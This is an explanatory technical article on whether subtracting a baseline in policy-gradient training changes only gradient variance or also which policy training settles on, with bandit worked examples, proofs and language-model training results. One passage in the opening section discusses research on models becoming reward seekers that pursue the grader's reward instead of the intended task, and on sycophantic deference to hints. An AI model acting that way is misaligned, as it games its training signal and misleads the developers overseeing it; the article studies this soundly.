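# Whether baselines change what policy-gradient training converges to or only its variance

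## Policy gradients, baselines and what is in dispute

Policy-gradient methods are algorithms for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The system acts according to a policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability in each state. After every action, the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Engineers use these methods to train robot controllers, game-playing programs and large language models. In a language model, the state is a prompt and the action is usually the whole response.

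A baseline is a number that the algorithm subtracts from the reward before it makes that shift. It may depend on the state but not on the action the policy took. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the usual textbook account, that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, "affecting only its variance", which is how much the update varies from one sample to the next. Since 2020, theorists have produced cases in which the baseline determines whether training finds the best policy. The two findings are compatible because "what training converges to" covers several different questions.

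### One update, worked through

The simplest setting is a bandit, a one-step choice among several arms (the name comes from slot machines), each with its own reward. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, work with a bandit whose three arms pay 1, 0.7 and 0. Their policy is a softmax policy. It keeps one number θ(a) for each arm and turns those numbers into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total:

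π(a) = exp θ(a) / Σ exp θ(a′), with the sum running over all arms a′.

The runs start from θ = (0, 3, 5), a poor starting point that gives the best arm a probability of about 0.6%, the middle arm 11.9% and the worthless arm 87.6%.

REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient algorithm, which Williams published in 1992, begins an update by sampling an arm from the policy. Suppose the middle arm comes up and pays r = 0.7. The algorithm subtracts the baseline b, and the difference r − b is the advantage. It then computes the score, the gradient of the log-probability of the sampled action with respect to the parameters, which is the direction in which a small change raises that action's probability fastest. For a softmax policy the score is 1 − π(a) in the sampled arm's own coordinate and minus the arm's probability in each of the others, here about (−0.01, 0.88, −0.88). The last operation is the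 step itself:

θ ← θ + α (r − b) ∇ log π(a),

where ∇ log π(a) is the score and α, the step size, sets how far the parameters move.

With b = 0, the advantage is 0.7 and the middle arm becomes more likely. With b = 1, the advantage is −0.3, so the same sample makes the middle arm less likely and the worthless arm more likely. A baseline can therefore reverse a single update. The average update over all three arms, weighted by their probabilities, is α times (0.005, 0.072, −0.078) for any value of b, because the scores average to zero. This average without the factor α is the expected gradient, and the fact that it does not depend on b is called baseline invariance.

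In tasks with many steps, the return, a discounted sum of the rewards still to come, replaces the single reward, and the baseline can differ from state to state. A common choice is the value baseline, which is the expected return from that state under the current policy. At the starting point of the three-arm bandit it equals about 0.09. With this baseline, an action becomes more likely if it does better than expected and less likely if it does worse, and the policy does not change if the action earns exactly the expected amount. In large problems the true value is unknown, so a second learned function has to estimate it, as Santana explains.

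Language model training often does without that second function. Instead, the algorithm samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward, called a group-mean baseline, as the baseline for each of them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, sample eight responses to each arithmetic question. If three are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.375, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.625 and each wrong one −0.375, before any rescaling. If all eight responses to a prompt earn the same reward, that prompt contributes nothing to the update.

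### Where the samples come from, and how far they move the policy

So far the policy that drew the samples has also been the policy being trained, which is called on-policy training. In off-policy training the samples come from a different policy, the behaviour policy, which may just be a copy of the model from a few updates ago. The standard correction multiplies each sample's contribution by an importance ratio, which is the current policy's probability of the sample divided by the behaviour policy's. If a response has probability 0.2 under the current policy and had probability 0.1 under the older copy that produced it, it counts double. For long responses the ratio can quickly move far from 1, because it is the product of the ratios for every token (the word fragments that a language model emits one at a time). If the current policy makes each of 200 tokens just 1% more likely, the ratio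 for the whole response is above 7.

Several of the disputed results concern a variant with much larger steps. Kakade (2001), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, proposed following the direction of steepest improvement, measured by the structure of the policy so that the direction doesn't depend on how the policy is parameterized. For the softmax bandit, the algorithm adds α (r − b) / π(a) to the sampled arm's parameter and leaves the others alone. Dividing by the action's probability causes problems because it makes the updates for rare actions very large. From the starting point above, with b = 0 and Chung and colleagues' step size of 0.025, sampling the best arm once raises its probability from 0.59% to 0.62% under REINFORCE and to 29% under the natural policy gradient.

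A jump this large is desirable when the lucky draw is the best arm, but less so when it is a mediocre arm that gives some reward. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) calls the same division "on-policy importance sampling". The name is confusing because importance sampling usually involves a second policy, while this division involves only one and corrects for the arms it did not try.

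### What "converges to" can mean

Someone who asks whether a baseline changes what training converges to could be asking any of the following.

1. At the present parameters, does the average update depend on the baseline?
2. Over many runs from the same start, does the spread of paths through the space of policies depend on it?
3. When the money or the time runs out, after a hundred updates or a hundred thousand, is the policy different?
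4. If training went on for ever, would it settle on a different policy?
5. Where several policies earn exactly the same reward, does the baseline affect which of them training ends up with?

With on-policy samples, the choice of baseline does not change the average update at a given policy, but it can change the path that training takes. Two runs with different baselines reach different parameters after their first sampled update, so their later average updates are taken at different policies. Chung and colleagues plotted fifteen runs of natural policy gradient for each baseline on a three-armed bandit, alongside the path of the exact gradient, which is the same for every baseline. Two of the baselines were half a unit above and half a unit below the one that minimises variance, so at any given policy their updates had equal variance. With the lower baseline, some runs ended on the arm with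 a reward of 0.7. With the higher one, all fifteen ended on the best arm, though some may have taken longer. This is a toy problem and an aggressive algorithm, but one counterexample is enough to show that two baselines can lead to different paths even when their updates have the same mean and variance at every policy.

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, sixty times with group-based advantages, from the same starting point and on the same prompts in the same order. The runs ended with personas as different as a universe-loving mystic and a Party loyalist. But the model chose its own rewards, so the runs were not all optimizing the same objective, and every run used the same kind of baseline. The experiment therefore illustrates how far training paths can drift apart but provides no evidence about why. The starting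 point is another possible cause of such drift. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates rich-get-richer dynamics, in which an early lead reinforces itself.

Proving what training converges to takes a separate argument from proving that it converges. For natural policy gradient with the value baseline on a bandit, Mei and colleagues first prove that the policy's expected reward converges with probability 1. Since the reward would also converge if a run got stuck on a suboptimal arm, they need a separate lemma, that the best arm's probability never falls to zero, to conclude that the reward converges to its maximum.

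Even then, convergence in the limit doesn't guarantee good performance within a training budget. In their theorem, the expected shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates, but the constant in front grows with the inverse square of the lowest probability that the best arm ever has. If that low point is typically one in a thousand, the constant is on the order of a million. Soubki and colleagues train for 100 updates. For a run of that length, a guarantee about infinite time can be true and still be of very little use to an engineer. A stalled run also doesn't establish what training converges to, because the policy may be on a plateau that it would leave with enough further updates.

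Most of this theory assumes that no two arms tie for best. The same bound divides by the gap between the best arm's reward and the runner-up's, so it becomes infinite when the two tie. It therefore doesn't determine which of the tied arms a run would favour, or whether the policy would go on mixing them. This hardly matters for a bandit, since the reward is the same, but it matters a good deal if the tied options are two ways for a model to behave.

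### Three views, and who has a stake in them

On the variance-only view, a baseline changes only how noisy the gradient estimate is, and a good one helps training reach the same result sooner. On the commitment view, which Chung and colleagues and Mei and colleagues defend, the baseline controls how strongly the policy shifts towards what it has just sampled, and so can determine whether some algorithms find the best policy. On the view that practice breaks the invariance, the textbook algebra is correct, but language model training often fails to meet its conditions, so even the average update depends on the baseline. This is clearest when the samples are off-policy and training doesn't fully correct for it.

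Nobody disputes the algebra. A defender of the variance-only view can accept every bandit counterexample and reply that natural policy gradient with one sample per update is very different from what laboratories run. Those who hold the commitment view can accept that the invariance holds at every point but deny that this determines where a training run ends up. The two sides disagree about which of the five questions practitioners should ask, and about whether effects that can be proved with three arms also occur in networks with billions of parameters.

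Whether baselines change what training converges to matters to people who worry about the goals a trained model acquires, because reward attaches to outputs, and quite different dispositions can produce the same outputs. Soubki and colleagues, for example, put a hint into each arithmetic prompt ("Another person suggested D") and rewarded only correct answers. A model can earn that reward by doing the arithmetic or, when the hint is right, by deferring to it. So they also measured how far a wrong hint pulled the model's answers, a form of sycophancy that is not part of the reward.

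The same worry applies beyond arithmetic. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) discusses the idea that selection during training gives some computations inside a model more influence over its actions and others less. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines which training pressures make some traits more common, and argues that a remedy for misaligned traits should address their cause. The trait that gets most attention is reward-seeking, where a model comes to pursue whatever produces its reward instead of the task its developers intended. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes this more likely. The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a test for reward-seeking and ran it on models at different stages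 of reinforcement learning, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) failed to replicate their result on the open model Olmo 3.

A model that does the task for its own sake and a model that does it to please the grader may earn identical rewards throughout training. In that case, the reward cannot determine which disposition the model learns. The result might depend on the starting probabilities of the two dispositions, the luck of early samples, or the baseline, which is the number the algorithm subtracts from the reward before each step.

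## The view that a baseline changes only the variance

The variance-only view rests on a short proof that a baseline does not change the average update, and on two arguments that extend this result from a single update to a whole training run.

### The proof and its conditions

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gives the proof in full. In each update, the baseline contributes −α b ∇ log π(a), so the task is to show that b ∇ log π(a) averages to zero. With E for the average over sampled actions and Σ for a sum over all actions:

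E[b ∇ log π(a)] = Σ π(a) b ∇ log π(a)

= b Σ π(a) ∇ log π(a)

= b Σ ∇π(a)

= b ∇ Σ π(a) = b ∇1 = 0.

The first line weights each action by π(a), which is correct only if the samples come from the current policy. The second takes b outside the sum, which requires the baseline to be independent of the sampled action, though it may depend on the state, past rewards or other samples. In the third line, π(a) cancels because the gradient of log π(a) is the gradient of π(a) divided by π(a). The last line holds because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are.

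This result applies to the whole update only if the update is also linear in the estimate, because linearity allows the average of (r − b) ∇ log π(a) to be split into a reward part and a baseline part. If the algorithm clips the estimate first, for example, the average of the clipped values generally differs from the clipped average. Language model training often violates at least one of these conditions.

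Williams proves a slightly more general result, in which each parameter can have its own baseline and its own step size, as long as neither depends on the sampled output. If the step sizes are all equal, the average update is the step size times the gradient of expected reward. If they are unequal but positive, the average update still points in a direction that increases expected reward wherever the gradient is not zero.

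### What the baseline does to the noise

A two-armed bandit is enough to show the effect. Suppose the arms give rewards of 1 and 0, and a sigmoid policy with a single parameter θ picks the better arm with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). At θ = 0, p is 0.5. The score is then 0.5 if the policy picks the better arm and −0.5 if it picks the worse one, so with a baseline b the gradient estimate is 0.5(1 − b) in the first case and 0.5b in the second.

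| Baseline | Estimate after the arm that pays 1 | Estimate after the arm that pays 0 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |

With b = 0.5, both draws give exactly the right step. With b = 2, drawing the better arm pushes the policy away from it, and drawing the worse arm pushes the policy towards the better one by twice as much. The mean stays at 0.25. Averaging several independent samples divides the variance by their number, so nine samples with b = 2 are as precise as one with b = 0. This is the sense in which a bad baseline only costs samples. (The baselines −1 and 2 have the same variance although one reinforces whatever comes up and the other discourages it, a difference that matters to the commitment view.)

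For a policy with many parameters, the natural measure of noise is the sum of the variances of all the components. Write s for the score, ‖s‖² for its squared length and J for the expected reward, so that ∇J is the expected gradient. The variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean:

V(b) = E[(r − b)² ‖s‖²] − ‖∇J‖².

By the proof above, the last term does not depend on b. Expanding the square gives a quadratic in b:

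V(b) = b² E‖s‖² − 2b E[r ‖s‖²] + E[r² ‖s‖²] − ‖∇J‖².

Setting the derivative to zero gives the minimum-variance baseline,

b* = E[r ‖s‖²] / E‖s‖²,

and completing the square gives

V(b) = V(b*) + (b − b*)² E‖s‖².

Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2001), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a decomposition of this kind for baselines that vary with the state. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, derived it for language model training and traced the formula for b* to the 2004 journal version of Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter's paper.

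The minimum-variance baseline, b*, is an average of the rewards in which actions with long scores count for more. Rare actions tend to have long scores, so b* can be far from the value baseline. With two actions, b* weights each action's reward by the probability of the *other* action. Dayan found this formula in 1990, as Weaver and Tao (2001) recount in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In the example, b* equals 1 − p. It coincides with the value baseline at p = 0.5, but when the policy picks the better arm 90% of the time, the value baseline is 0.9 and b* is 0.1. At that point the variance is 0.0576 with the value baseline, 64 times the variance of 0.0009 with no baseline. The usual remark that baselines reduce variance is therefore not always true, even for the value baseline, which is the most common choice.

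### From one update to a whole run

A defender of the variance-only view needs more than the proof, because nobody trains for one update. The first additional argument concerns progress per update. Assume that the reward surface is smooth, meaning that the gradients at two points differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the points. Then for any step αg,

J(θ + αg) ≥ J(θ) + α ∇J·g − ½ L α² ‖g‖².

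If g is a sampled gradient estimate with mean ∇J and variance V(b), averaging both sides gives

E[J(θ + αg)] ≥ J(θ) + α ‖∇J‖² − ½ L α² (‖∇J‖² + V(b)).

The baseline appears in the inequality only through V(b). The guaranteed gain is proportional to the step size, while the loss is proportional to the square of the step size, so smaller steps can compensate for a noisy baseline. In the two-arm example, where L is about 0.096, the inequality guarantees average progress from p = 0.5 for step sizes up to about 21 with b = 0.5 and up to about 2.1 with b = 2.

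Summing the inequality over many updates, with suitably shrinking steps, shows that the average squared gradient tends to zero for any baseline that keeps the variance bounded. Training therefore keeps returning to points where the gradient is nearly zero. Not all of these points give high reward. In the two-arm example, the gradient is p(1 − p), which tends to zero as p approaches either 0 or 1.

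The other argument concerns the path. Each update is α times the sum of ∇J and a noise term that averages zero given everything that came before. Fix an amount of training time T and take T/α updates, so that smaller steps mean more of them. Because the noise terms average zero in this way, their variances add up, to about (T/α) × α²V = αTV. This total goes to zero as the step size does. What is left is the sum of the terms α∇J, and it approaches the solution of the differential equation

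dθ/dt = ∇J(θ),

which does not contain b. With small enough steps, then, noisy ascent follows the same curve for every baseline.

In the two-arm example, exact ascent moves θ by 1.86 by T = 10, raising p from 0.5 to about 0.87. With b = 2 and α = 0.01, reaching T = 10 takes 1,000 updates, and the accumulated noise in θ has a standard deviation of at most 0.25. With α = 0.0001, it takes 100,000 updates, and the standard deviation is at most 0.025. The argument fixes T before shrinking the step size, so it doesn't cover a run that continues indefinitely with a fixed step size.

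### How the view became standard

Researchers were using baselines before anyone could justify a particular one. In a 1984 thesis, Richard Sutton tested "reinforcement comparison", which subtracts a running estimate of the reward from each new reward, and argued that it should speed up learning. Williams then proved that such a baseline introduces no bias, but noted that the theorem gives "no basis for choosing" between baselines. Dayan proposed choosing the baseline that minimizes variance. In simulations, learning seemed slightly faster with this baseline than with the average reward, though Williams thought a convincing advantage "remains to be demonstrated".

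Weaver and Tao studied tasks with many steps, where noise was the main practical obstacle. The usual remedy was to discount later rewards heavily, which reduces the variance but biases the gradient. A baseline could reduce the variance without adding bias. Weaver and Tao also corrected an earlier analysis by Marbach and Tsitsiklis, who had believed that moving the baseline away from the average reward introduces a bias proportional to the distance. The coefficient of that bias is zero, so moving the baseline introduces no bias.

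Their paper's main theorem is that the best constant baseline approaches the long-run average reward as the discount factor approaches 1, where later rewards count almost fully. To check this, they estimated gradients in a three-state system 300 times for each combination of baseline and discount factor. The best baseline rose from about 0.6 times the average reward at a discount factor of 0.4 to almost exactly the average at 0.99. Dayan's formula does not contradict this, because it covers one-step problems, which have no later rewards to discount.

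They also trained 100 controllers with a baseline and 100 without on the acrobot, a simulated two-link gymnast on a high bar. With the average-reward baseline, all but a few matched the best controller they had designed by hand. Without it, the controllers reached that level far less reliably. If a baseline changes only the variance, this difference came from noise that longer training or smaller steps would remove. But the experiment doesn't show whether the controllers that fell short were learning slowly or were stuck.

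Sutton (1999) wrote that using a learned value function to reduce variance "appears to be" essential for rapid learning. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook presents baselines in the same terms, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still cites Sutton for the claim that baselines reduce variance without changing the expected gradient.

### When the baseline includes the sample itself

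The group-mean baseline seems to break the independence condition, because each response's own reward is part of the average that the algorithm subtracts from it. For on-policy training the violation turns out to be harmless. Let G be the number of responses to a prompt, R_i the reward of response i, R̄ the mean of all G rewards and b_i the mean of the other G − 1. Then

R_i − R̄ = ((G − 1)/G) (R_i − b_i).

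The leave-one-out baseline b_i depends only on the other responses, which the model samples independently, so the proof applies to it. Using the group mean instead multiplies each sample's update by (G − 1)/G.

In the earlier example, three of the eight responses are right. For a right response, the other seven have an average reward of 2/7, so the leave-one-out advantage is 0.714. Multiplying by 7/8 gives 0.625, the advantage when the baseline is the group mean. For a wrong response, the same factor turns −0.429 into −0.375. Han and Hu conclude that RLOO, an algorithm that uses the leave-one-out baseline, is practically equivalent to Dr. GRPO, which uses the group mean, because the constant factor can be offset by adjusting the learning rate.

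The factor is constant only if every prompt gets the same number of responses. It is 1/2 for groups of two and 15/16 for groups of sixteen, so a run that mixed the two sizes would weight them differently. The equivalence also doesn't extend to GRPO, the widely used algorithm from which Dr. GRPO derives, because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which differs from group to group.

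Han and Hu's formulas give the variance that remains when the group mean is the baseline, at least in the on-policy case. Estimating the mean reward from the group, rather than knowing it exactly, adds variance that falls with the square of the group size. Using the mean instead of the minimum-variance baseline adds variance that falls only in proportion to the group size, so this second effect is larger in large groups, unless the mean happens to be optimal. They expect the best baseline to lie above the mean in language model training, because longer responses have longer score vectors and tend to earn more reward. They base this on general experience with such training and report no measurement of the gap.

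### Measurements in language model training

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* measures variance directly. Its algorithm, MaxRL, is designed to raise the logarithm of the success probability, which gives hard prompts more weight. For each prompt, it averages the scores of the correct responses and subtracts the average score of all the responses. This second average has mean zero, by the proof above, and acts as a baseline. The researchers used pre-generated pools of 512 responses for each of 16 prompts from two sets of mathematics problems, and 1,024 for each of 256 mazes. For group sizes from 4 to 128, they drew four batches, computed the gradient for each and measured how much the four gradients varied.

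Subtracting the average score lowered the variance in every task. The difference was largest for small groups and almost zero for large ones. Four gradients give only a rough estimate of variance, but the direction of the effect was the same throughout. The experiments used MaxRL rather than plain REINFORCE, so the finding does not carry over directly to the group-mean baseline in ordinary training. According to the paper, no theorem guarantees a reduction, which is consistent with the two-arm example at p = 0.9.

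*V0.5* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes a more ambitious attempt to benefit from a better baseline. Its algorithm starts with only four responses per prompt, so the group mean is very noisy. It combines that mean with a forecast from a frozen value model, a separate network that predicts the policy's success on a new prompt from the policy's recent results on others. The algorithm relies on the forecast when the observed rewards are consistent with it. When they contradict it, the algorithm gives the group mean more weight and may sample further responses, up to about sixteen.

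Their theorem bounds the gradient's variance by the sum of three terms: the variance with the exact value baseline, the baseline's mean squared error times the average squared length of the score, and a term proportional to the baseline's bias. This is the earlier parabola expanded around the value baseline, and the bias term arises because the parabola's minimum is generally elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems. The gradient norm (the length of the gradient vector) was lower and steadier than under GRPO, and accuracy was more than 10% higher on some of the six benchmarks. In a separate test with fixed groups, runs with four or eight responses per prompt outperformed GRPO with sixteen, using the same amount of compute per update, but runs with one or two failed to converge.

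These results support using better baselines in practice, but they are weaker evidence about variance than the MaxRL measurement, because a gradient's norm can be small either when the gradient contains little noise or when the average gradient is small. The GRPO runs also penalized drift from a reference model and the V0.5 runs did not, so the baseline may not account for the whole difference in accuracy.

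### One update and the next

The variance-only view predicts that a baseline makes training faster and steadier, but it implies little about where training ends. The invariance proof covers only one update from a given policy, and the baseline affects which policy the next update starts from.

In the two-arm bandit, the choice of baseline changes the average second update. Suppose training starts at θ = 0 with a step size of 1. With b = 0.5, every run moves to θ = 0.25, where the expected gradient is 0.246. With b = 2, half the runs move to −0.5 and half to 1, where the expected gradients are 0.235 and 0.197, an average of 0.216. The expected gradient at each of these policies is still independent of b, but it is a nonlinear function of θ, and the two baselines spread the runs differently, so the averages differ. The difference shrinks with the square of the step size and is only a few millionths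 at a step size of 0.01, which is why the small-step argument works. This example does not show whether such differences can build up over a long run at a realistic step size.

Williams warned in the 1992 paper that the theorem does not directly predict where training ends up, and gave an example in which it can end up in the wrong place. Linear reward-inaction, an older learning rule for choosing between two actions, is a REINFORCE algorithm with a baseline of zero. It eventually settles on a single action with probability 1. Although the average update always favours the better action, there is always some chance that the rule settles on the worse one, much as a random walk that drifts to the right can still fall off the left-hand end. But if the two actions have fixed rewards and the baseline lies between those rewards, every sample moves the policy towards the better action. Williams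 conjectured that the baseline affects how often a REINFORCE algorithm reaches a local peak in expected reward, and that there is always some chance, usually small, that the algorithm ends somewhere worse.

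## The view that a baseline governs how quickly a policy commits

Linear reward-inaction, Williams's example of a rule that can settle on the worse of two actions, has a baseline of zero and works with rewards that are never negative. It can therefore reinforce the action it has just tried but never discourage it. Chung and colleagues (2020, revised 2021) treat this as one end of a scale. They argue that the baseline sets how strongly a policy commits to the actions it samples, and that two baselines with exactly the same variance can lie at opposite ends of that scale.

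### The sign of the advantage

In the bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, a baseline of −1 gives advantages of 2, 1.7 and 1. All three are positive, so drawing any arm makes it more likely to be drawn again. Chung and colleagues call this behaviour committal. With a baseline of 2, the advantages are −1, −1.3 and −2, so drawing any arm makes it less likely to be drawn again, and the behaviour is non-committal. The policy still learns, because the penalty for drawing the worst arm is twice the penalty for drawing the best. The committal rate formally measures this behaviour as how fast an action's probability approaches 1 if that action is drawn every time. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* takes this measure from an earlier paper.

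A pessimistic baseline, one below most of the rewards, thus makes the policy more likely to repeat an action, while an optimistic one makes it more likely to try others. Sutton and Barto's textbook describes a similar trick for a different kind of bandit algorithm, which keeps a running estimate of each arm's reward and always pulls the arm with the highest estimate. If the estimates start far above any actual reward, each pull lowers that arm's estimate and leaves another arm with the highest, so the algorithm tries every arm before it settles. This optimism wears off as the estimates approach the true rewards. The effect of a fixed baseline above every reward doesn't wear off, so the policy keeps moving away from whatever action it has just taken.

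The baseline acts as a hidden exploration setting. But extreme baselines also make the updates noisier, so someone who thinks baselines affect only variance could attribute any difference to noise.

### Equal variance, different runs

Chung and colleagues answer this objection by comparing baselines with equal variance. The variance is a parabola centred on b*, so the baselines b* + ε and b* − ε are equally noisy for any ε, and any difference in how they train must come from something other than variance.

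A bandit with two arms that pay 1 and 0 illustrates this. Let p be the probability of choosing the better arm. Under natural policy gradient, drawing the better arm changes θ by α(1 − b)/p, and drawing the worse one changes it by αb/(1 − p). The average change is α for any baseline b, and b* is 1 − p. For p = 0.1 and ε = 1.5, the changes in θ, in units of the step size α, are as follows.

| Baseline | After the worse arm (90% of draws) | After the better arm (10%) | Mean | Variance |
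|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 (b* − 1.5) | −0.67 | 16 | 1 | 25 |
| 0.9 (b*) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.4 (b* + 1.5) | 2.67 | −14 | 1 | 25 |

The noise in the bottom row is the mirror image of the noise in the top row. With the pessimistic baseline, nine draws in ten push the policy slightly away from the better arm, and the tenth moves it back in one very large step. With the optimistic baseline, nine draws in ten push the policy towards the better arm. The means and variances match, but a run that gets only typical draws for a while will reach a quite different policy depending on the baseline.

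The three-arm experiment also compares two equally noisy baselines, and only the lower one left some runs on the arm that pays 0.7. Under the exact gradient, the 0.7 arm overtakes the worthless arm after about 114 updates, and the best arm overtakes the 0.7 arm only after about 400. The policy therefore mostly draws the 0.7 arm for a long stretch, and a committal baseline can fix it there. Some runs also ended on that arm with b*, the least noisy baseline, but none did with the value baseline.

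The two baselines that never failed were both noisier than one that did fail. Fifteen runs are not many, since a baseline that fails one time in ten would still have no failures in fifteen runs about a fifth of the time. Chung and colleagues repeated the experiment with forty runs and found a weaker effect when the starting policy was milder or uniform, and when the steps were small. In the first version of the paper, however, the runs with a low baseline that did reach the best arm got there faster than the others.

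The value baseline's success needs explaining, because its variance can be much larger than the minimum. Chung and colleagues point out that this baseline equals b* minus a term that depends on the covariance between an action's reward and the squared length of its score. During training, well-rewarded actions become likely, and likely actions have short scores. The covariance therefore tends to turn negative, and the value baseline is then above b*. With two arms the difference is 2p − 1, so the value baseline exceeds b* as soon as the policy prefers the better arm. The value baseline also adjusts as the policy changes. If the policy drifts towards the arm with reward 0.7, the expected reward approaches 0.7, and further draws of that arm reinforce it less and less.

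### A trap with two arms

With a fixed negative baseline, natural policy gradient can get stuck permanently on the worse of two arms, at any fixed step size. With b = −1, α = 1 and equal starting probabilities, drawing the worse arm first lowers θ from 0 to −2, because that arm's reward of 0 is still above the baseline. The better arm then has a 12% chance of being drawn. A second bad draw cuts that to 4% and a third to 1.5%. The chance shrinks so fast that the probability of never drawing the better arm is about 41%. In the general proof, every bad draw likewise lowers θ by at least α times the size of b, so the better arm's probability falls at least exponentially with each bad draw. The probability of never drawing it, which is the product of the chances of each successive bad draw, therefore stays above zero.

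Chung and colleagues ran this bandit with b = −1 for 200 steps, 100 times at each of three step sizes. The policy ended on the worse arm in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

This is consistent with baseline invariance, because the average of θ over all runs still rises by α at every update. When the better arm's probability is one in a thousand, a single draw of it would raise θ by 2,000α. These rare, large increases keep the average rising while θ continues to fall in most of the trapped runs. The parameter therefore converges to the right answer in expectation, but not in every run. Standard convergence theorems rule this out by assuming that the variance is bounded. Here the variance grows without limit as the policy approaches either arm, unless the baseline tracks b* closely enough.

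Chung and colleagues then let the baseline change with the policy, keeping it a constant distance ε from b*. The outcome depends on ε in three ways.

If ε is below −1, the policy can still become trapped. A bad draw changes θ by α(1 + ε/(1 − p)), which is negative however unlikely the better arm has become, so nothing stops further bad draws from making that arm even less likely.

If ε lies between −1 and 1, the policy converges to the better arm. For a slightly pessimistic baseline, such as ε = −0.5, both possible draws raise θ whenever p is below 0.5, so p cannot stay low for long. When p is near 1, one draw of the worse arm sends it back to a low value. But each time p rises, there is some chance that it never falls back again, and with unlimited attempts this eventually happens. For ε = 0.5, both draws raise θ once p is above 0.5, so p never falls after that.

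If ε is 1 or more, every draw of the better arm lowers θ. The policy still comes as close to the better arm as one likes at some point, since bad draws keep sending it back up, but it has no guarantee of staying there. (The case of exactly −1 is unresolved. In simulations some runs seemed to get stuck, but there is no proof that they do.)

The trap with two arms therefore requires a baseline below both rewards. This can easily arise without anyone choosing it. For example, rewards of 2 and 1 with no baseline produce the same updates as rewards of 1 and 0 with a baseline of −1.

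### When the least noisy baseline is the wrong one

With two arms the minimum-variance baseline is safe, since every draw then moves θ up by exactly α. The main theorem of Chung and colleagues is that a third arm can make it unsafe. Their example again uses rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 and starts from a uniform policy, where b* is the average of the three rewards, about 0.57. The middle arm's reward is higher than that, so drawing it makes it more probable. As its probability grows, those of the other two arms shrink equally, and b* moves towards the average of their rewards, which is 0.5. The middle arm's advantage therefore never drops below 0.13, and its parameter rises by at least a fixed amount at each draw. The two-arm argument then applies again, so the policy may draw the middle arm forever.

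A baseline between the best and second-best rewards, which Chung and colleagues call a gap baseline, prevents this. With a baseline of 0.85, the three advantages are 0.15, −0.15 and −0.85. Every draw then either raises the best arm's parameter or lowers another arm's, so the best arm's probability never falls below its starting value. The policy therefore keeps drawing the best arm, and each such draw raises its parameter by at least 0.15α, while the other parameters never rise. The policy converges to the best arm with probability 1, although these updates are noisier than those with b*.

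The theorem shows that the minimum-variance baseline can fail, but not how often. With natural policy gradient from a uniform start and a step size of 1, the chance of drawing only the middle arm is about 0.5%. At the experiment's step size of 0.025, it is below one in 10^80. These figures leave out runs that fail later, after some mixed draws, but they are consistent with the weaker effects that Chung and colleagues saw from uniform starts and with small steps. The risk of failure is greatest when the best arm starts with a low probability and the steps are large.

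Gap baselines are also hard to set in practice, because an engineer has to know the two highest rewards, which is much of what training is supposed to discover. The exception is when a grader awards only 1 or 0, since any baseline strictly between those values separates right answers from wrong ones. The group mean does this whenever a group contains both. Chung and colleagues conclude more broadly that the sign of the advantage matters more than its variance, and that a good baseline gives positive advantages to good outcomes and negative ones to the rest.

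### Four rooms

To test the idea in a task with many steps, Chung and colleagues built a 10-by-10 grid divided into four rooms. The agent starts in the upper left room. The two neighbouring rooms contain goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the furthest room contains one worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the shortest routes return about 0.27, 0.54 and 0.87, so the furthest goal is still the best, but the agent has to pass up two nearer rewards to reach it.

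In the revised paper, the agent learned by natural policy gradient, with 50 runs per baseline. Each state's baseline was its b* plus a constant ε. Lower baselines made the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability across actions, fall sooner and tended to leave the agent with a suboptimal policy. With ε = −1 the returns were 0, meaning the agent did not reach even the nearest goal. High baselines kept the entropy up, but the policies did not fully converge.

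Both failures result from the size of the shift. All action values in this task lie between 0 and 1, and so does b*, which is a weighted average of them. Lowering the baseline by 1 therefore makes every advantage zero or positive, and the agent commits to whatever it tries first, even walking into a wall. Raising it by 1 makes every advantage zero or negative, so training pushes the policy away from even the best route.

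The first version of the paper used the same rooms with ordinary policy gradient, 100 runs per setting and a single fixed baseline for the whole task. The best baseline was 0.5, which is almost a gap baseline. Reaching the goal worth 0.6 by the shortest route still gives an advantage of 0.04, but this is small compared with 0.37 for the best goal. Agents with lower baselines often settled early on a goal in a neighbouring room. In a smaller 5-by-5 grid, with a near goal worth 0.8 and a far one worth 1, higher baselines made the agent more likely to learn to go to the far goal. Negative baselines led to faster convergence, sometimes on the wrong goal. These experiments did not hold the variance equal, so they can't separate the effect of commitment from the effect of noise.

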